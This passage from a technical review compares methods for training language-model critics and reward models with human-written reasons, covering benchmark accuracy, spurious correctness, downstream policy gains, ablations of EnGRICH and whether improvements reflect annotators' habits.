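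| EnGRICH | Gemma3-12B | 7 | 67.4 | 70.3 |

The rationale-consistency reward produced the largest gains, especially on JudgeBench, where accuracy rose from 70.0% to 79.1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 75.7% to 82.0% for the larger one. On RM-Bench, which tests whether style biases a critic's judgments, the gains were 3.1 and 2.2 points.

Li and colleagues could not reproduce such gains when they re-implemented two of the earlier methods. On Gemma3-12B, the rationale-consistency reward averaged 66.6% and RM-NLHF 67.2%, both slightly below training on verdicts alone. On Qwen3-4B, all three were within 0.4 points of one another. The rationale-consistency reward was at a disadvantage because only 12,000 of the 60,000 training pairs had the human critiques it needs. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, but with a third as many human critiques as in its original experiment. Researchers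 also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

Training on verdicts alone can make a critic's reasons worse. It raised Qwen3-14B's label accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but it also raised spurious correctness (correct verdicts with wrong reasons) from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align lowered that rate to 29.2%. Training on verdicts alone doesn't always have this effect, since it left the 8-billion-parameter model's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 almost unchanged.

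Wang and colleagues also found that training on verdicts alone reduced the share of human reasons their model gave on HelpSteer3, from 25% to 21%. The share of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Checking an answer for errors takes more work than praising it, but training on verdicts alone rewards both equally.

### Do the policies improve?

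Policies improved with all four methods, usually by a few points. For three of them, the table compares the starting policy with policies trained using each kind of critic. The first two rows are averages over eight tests.

| Critic and test | Starting policy | Critic rewarded for verdicts only | Critic rewarded for reasons too |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Align 8B, average | 53.9 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| R-Align 14B, average | 53.9 | 59.4 | 61.7 |
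| Rationale consistency, Arena-Hard hard prompts | 12.6 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Rationale consistency, Arena-Hard creative writing | 41.1 | 62.0 | 69.1 |
| EnGRICH, IFEval | 84.8 | 83.7 | 87.1 |
| EnGRICH, AlpacaEval 2 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 42.8 |
| EnGRICH, Arena-Hard creative writing | 15.2 | 19.2 | 21.4 |

The first row addresses the main weakness of the comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, because both critics started from the same model, saw the same training pairs and ended with almost the same average label accuracy. They differed mainly in their reasons, and the critic with better reasons produced a better policy. The critic trained only on verdicts produced a slightly worse policy than untrained Qwen3-8B used as a critic (57.6 against 58.1).

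That is better evidence that reasons matter, but it comes from one run per critic, and the improvement was uneven. On IFBench, where programs check whether the policy followed instructions, the starting policy scored 32.0%, the policy trained with the verdict-only critic 30.3%, and the policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter R-Align critic 26.9%. The largest gains came on WildBench and Arena-Hard, where language models judge the answers and may share some of the critic's preferences.

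EnGRICH did better on IFEval, a similar test also scored by programs. Its policy followed every instruction in 471 of 541 prompts, compared with 459 for the starting policy and 453 for the policy trained with the verdict-only critic. This is encouraging because the result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, but the 18-prompt lead over the verdict-only policy comes from a single run and could partly be luck.

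The RM-NLHF paper compares two trained policies directly. Averaged over four language models acting as judges, the policy whose critic had learned from human reasons won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. It also wrote shorter answers, so length doesn't explain the wins. The margin depended heavily on the judge. The policy won 57.7% and lost 34.4% with Gemini 3 Pro, but won only 47.2% and lost 41.6% with Kimi K2.5.

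### What EnGRICH learns from 12,000 human critiques

EnGRICH needs human critiques for only a fifth of its 60,000 training pairs. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns these critiques into lists of key points, and the checklist writer is trained to produce similar lists from the prompt and answers alone. Its training then continues alongside the critic's. On pairs with human critiques, a checklist gets a higher reward if it ranks the critic's attempts in the same order as the human-derived list does. On the other pairs, it gets a higher reward if it scores critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones.

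The method also helps the critic with difficult pairs. The critic writes eight critiques of each pair, and if all eight verdicts are wrong, all eight earn 0 and the critic learns nothing from them. EnGRICH then shows the critic one of its failed critiques with the marked checklist, but not the correct verdict, and asks for another attempt. If the new verdict is right, the new critique replaces the old one. If it earned 1.33, its reward would be 1.17 above the group's average, and the critic would learn to write more critiques like it. But this step accepts any new critique with the right verdict, so it can also reward a lucky change of verdict.

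Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The table shows average accuracy over seven tests, calculated from the published scores, and CC-F1, a measure of agreement with human critiques. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Accuracy, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy, Gemma3-12B | CC-F1, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 69.2 | 70.3 | 19.36 |
| No second attempts | 68.3 | 69.3 | 18.22 |
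| No reward for key points | 66.9 | 68.2 | 14.96 |
| Checklists used only on pairs with human critiques | 67.2 | 67.4 | 17.44 |
| Checklist writer stops learning after the human critiques | 66.2 | 66.7 | 16.37 |
| Verdict reward only | 65.9 | 67.4 | – |

In the fifth row, a checklist writer that learned only from the human critiques and then stopped was hardly any better than no checklist, and on Gemma3-12B it was slightly worse. The gain depended on adjusting the checklists during training, and for 48,000 of the pairs only the preference labels guided that adjustment. Human critiques gave the checklist writer a useful start, but much of the remaining gain seems to have come from the labels.

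Accuracy and the quality of the critiques still rose with the number of human critiques, which Li and colleagues varied from 0 to 12,000 while keeping all 60,000 pairs and labels.

Even so, agreement with people remained low. CC-F1 compares all of a critic's claims with a list of human reasons, on pairs where every critic in the comparison chose the right answer. The full method scored 19.36% on Gemma3-12B and 18.18% on Qwen3-4B. These scores are low partly because critics make many claims, and each extra claim lowers F1. If annotators gave four reasons, a critic that made ten claims would score only 57% even if it covered all four. A score of 19% would mean that it covered about 1.4 of them.

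The result is very different under RM-NLHF's more lenient core-argument test, with only 17.1% of the same critic's right verdicts accompanied by flawed critiques. So the critic often gives the main reason but adds claims that the annotators didn't make. Someone would have to check those claims to know whether they are valid, trivial or false.

### Can another model use the critiques?

A critique that identifies a real fault should help another model correct it. To test this, Li and colleagues had two language models write eight answers to each mathematics problem, coding problem and general request. Each critic chose two of the eight answers and criticised them, and the model that wrote them used the critique to produce a final version. The improvement over answering directly was larger with EnGRICH than with the three rival critics.

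Because each critic chose its own pair of answers, the gain reflects both better selection and better advice. An earlier experiment with RM-NLHF gives separate figures. In that experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers by a much weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table shows results before and after revision, in per cent.

| Test | One direct answer | Best of eight, verdict-only critic | Best of eight, RM-NLHF | Revised, verdict-only critic | Revised, RM-NLHF |
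|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 62.9 | 66.0 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 68.4 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 77.1 | 75.0 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 87.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

RM-NLHF already led on mathematics and code before anyone used its critiques, and revision narrowed the lead, from 11 points to 5 on code. In this experiment, learning from human reasons mainly made the critic better at choosing answers, and EnGRICH's gains may also come from better choices.

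The verdict-only critic chose slightly worse code when it had more programs to choose from. It picked a working program 76.3% of the time from two, 75.8% from four and 75.0% from eight, all below the 77.1% for a single answer. These differences amount to only a few problems, but a critic that judged code by its appearance would show the same pattern, because a larger set would include more attractive programs that don't work.

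### Better judgement or the annotators' habits?

A critic trained on human reasons might judge better, or it might only learn what a particular group of annotators tends to mention. Results on HelpSteer3 can't show which, because all four methods take their human critiques from the same dataset.

Results on other tests suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. The rationale-consistency reward brought its largest gains on JudgeBench, where labels depend on which answer is correct, not on what annotators like to write about. EnGRICH raised Gemma3-12B's accuracy by 4.2 points on RewardBench 2 but by only 1.9 on HelpSteer3, the annotators' own data. If the critic had only learned the annotators' habits, the gain should have been largest on HelpSteer3.

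These gains don't show that the reasons had to come from people. R-Align also worked, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for most of its training data, so reasons from almost any competent source might help. None of the four studies compared human-written and model-written reasons for the same pairs.

Improvements in the critiques themselves are easier to explain as learned habits. After training with the rationale-consistency reward, one-sided praise fell to 0.05% of the critic's reasons. But Wang and colleagues had removed praise from the human lists, so a critic could never gain reward by praising an answer. RM-NLHF's critic also came to use words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less. This change may reflect closer checking, or just the vocabulary of annotators whose job was to explain what was wrong.

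Wang and colleagues' second test set gives the best indication of how far such habits explain the gains. Training raised the share of human reasons that the critic also gave from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3, but only from 23.9% to 25.3% on creative texts with reasons from a different group of annotators. Most of the gain therefore didn't carry over to new people and material. The human reasons did, however, prevent a decline that training on verdicts alone caused on both sets, lowering the share on the creative texts to 16.8%.
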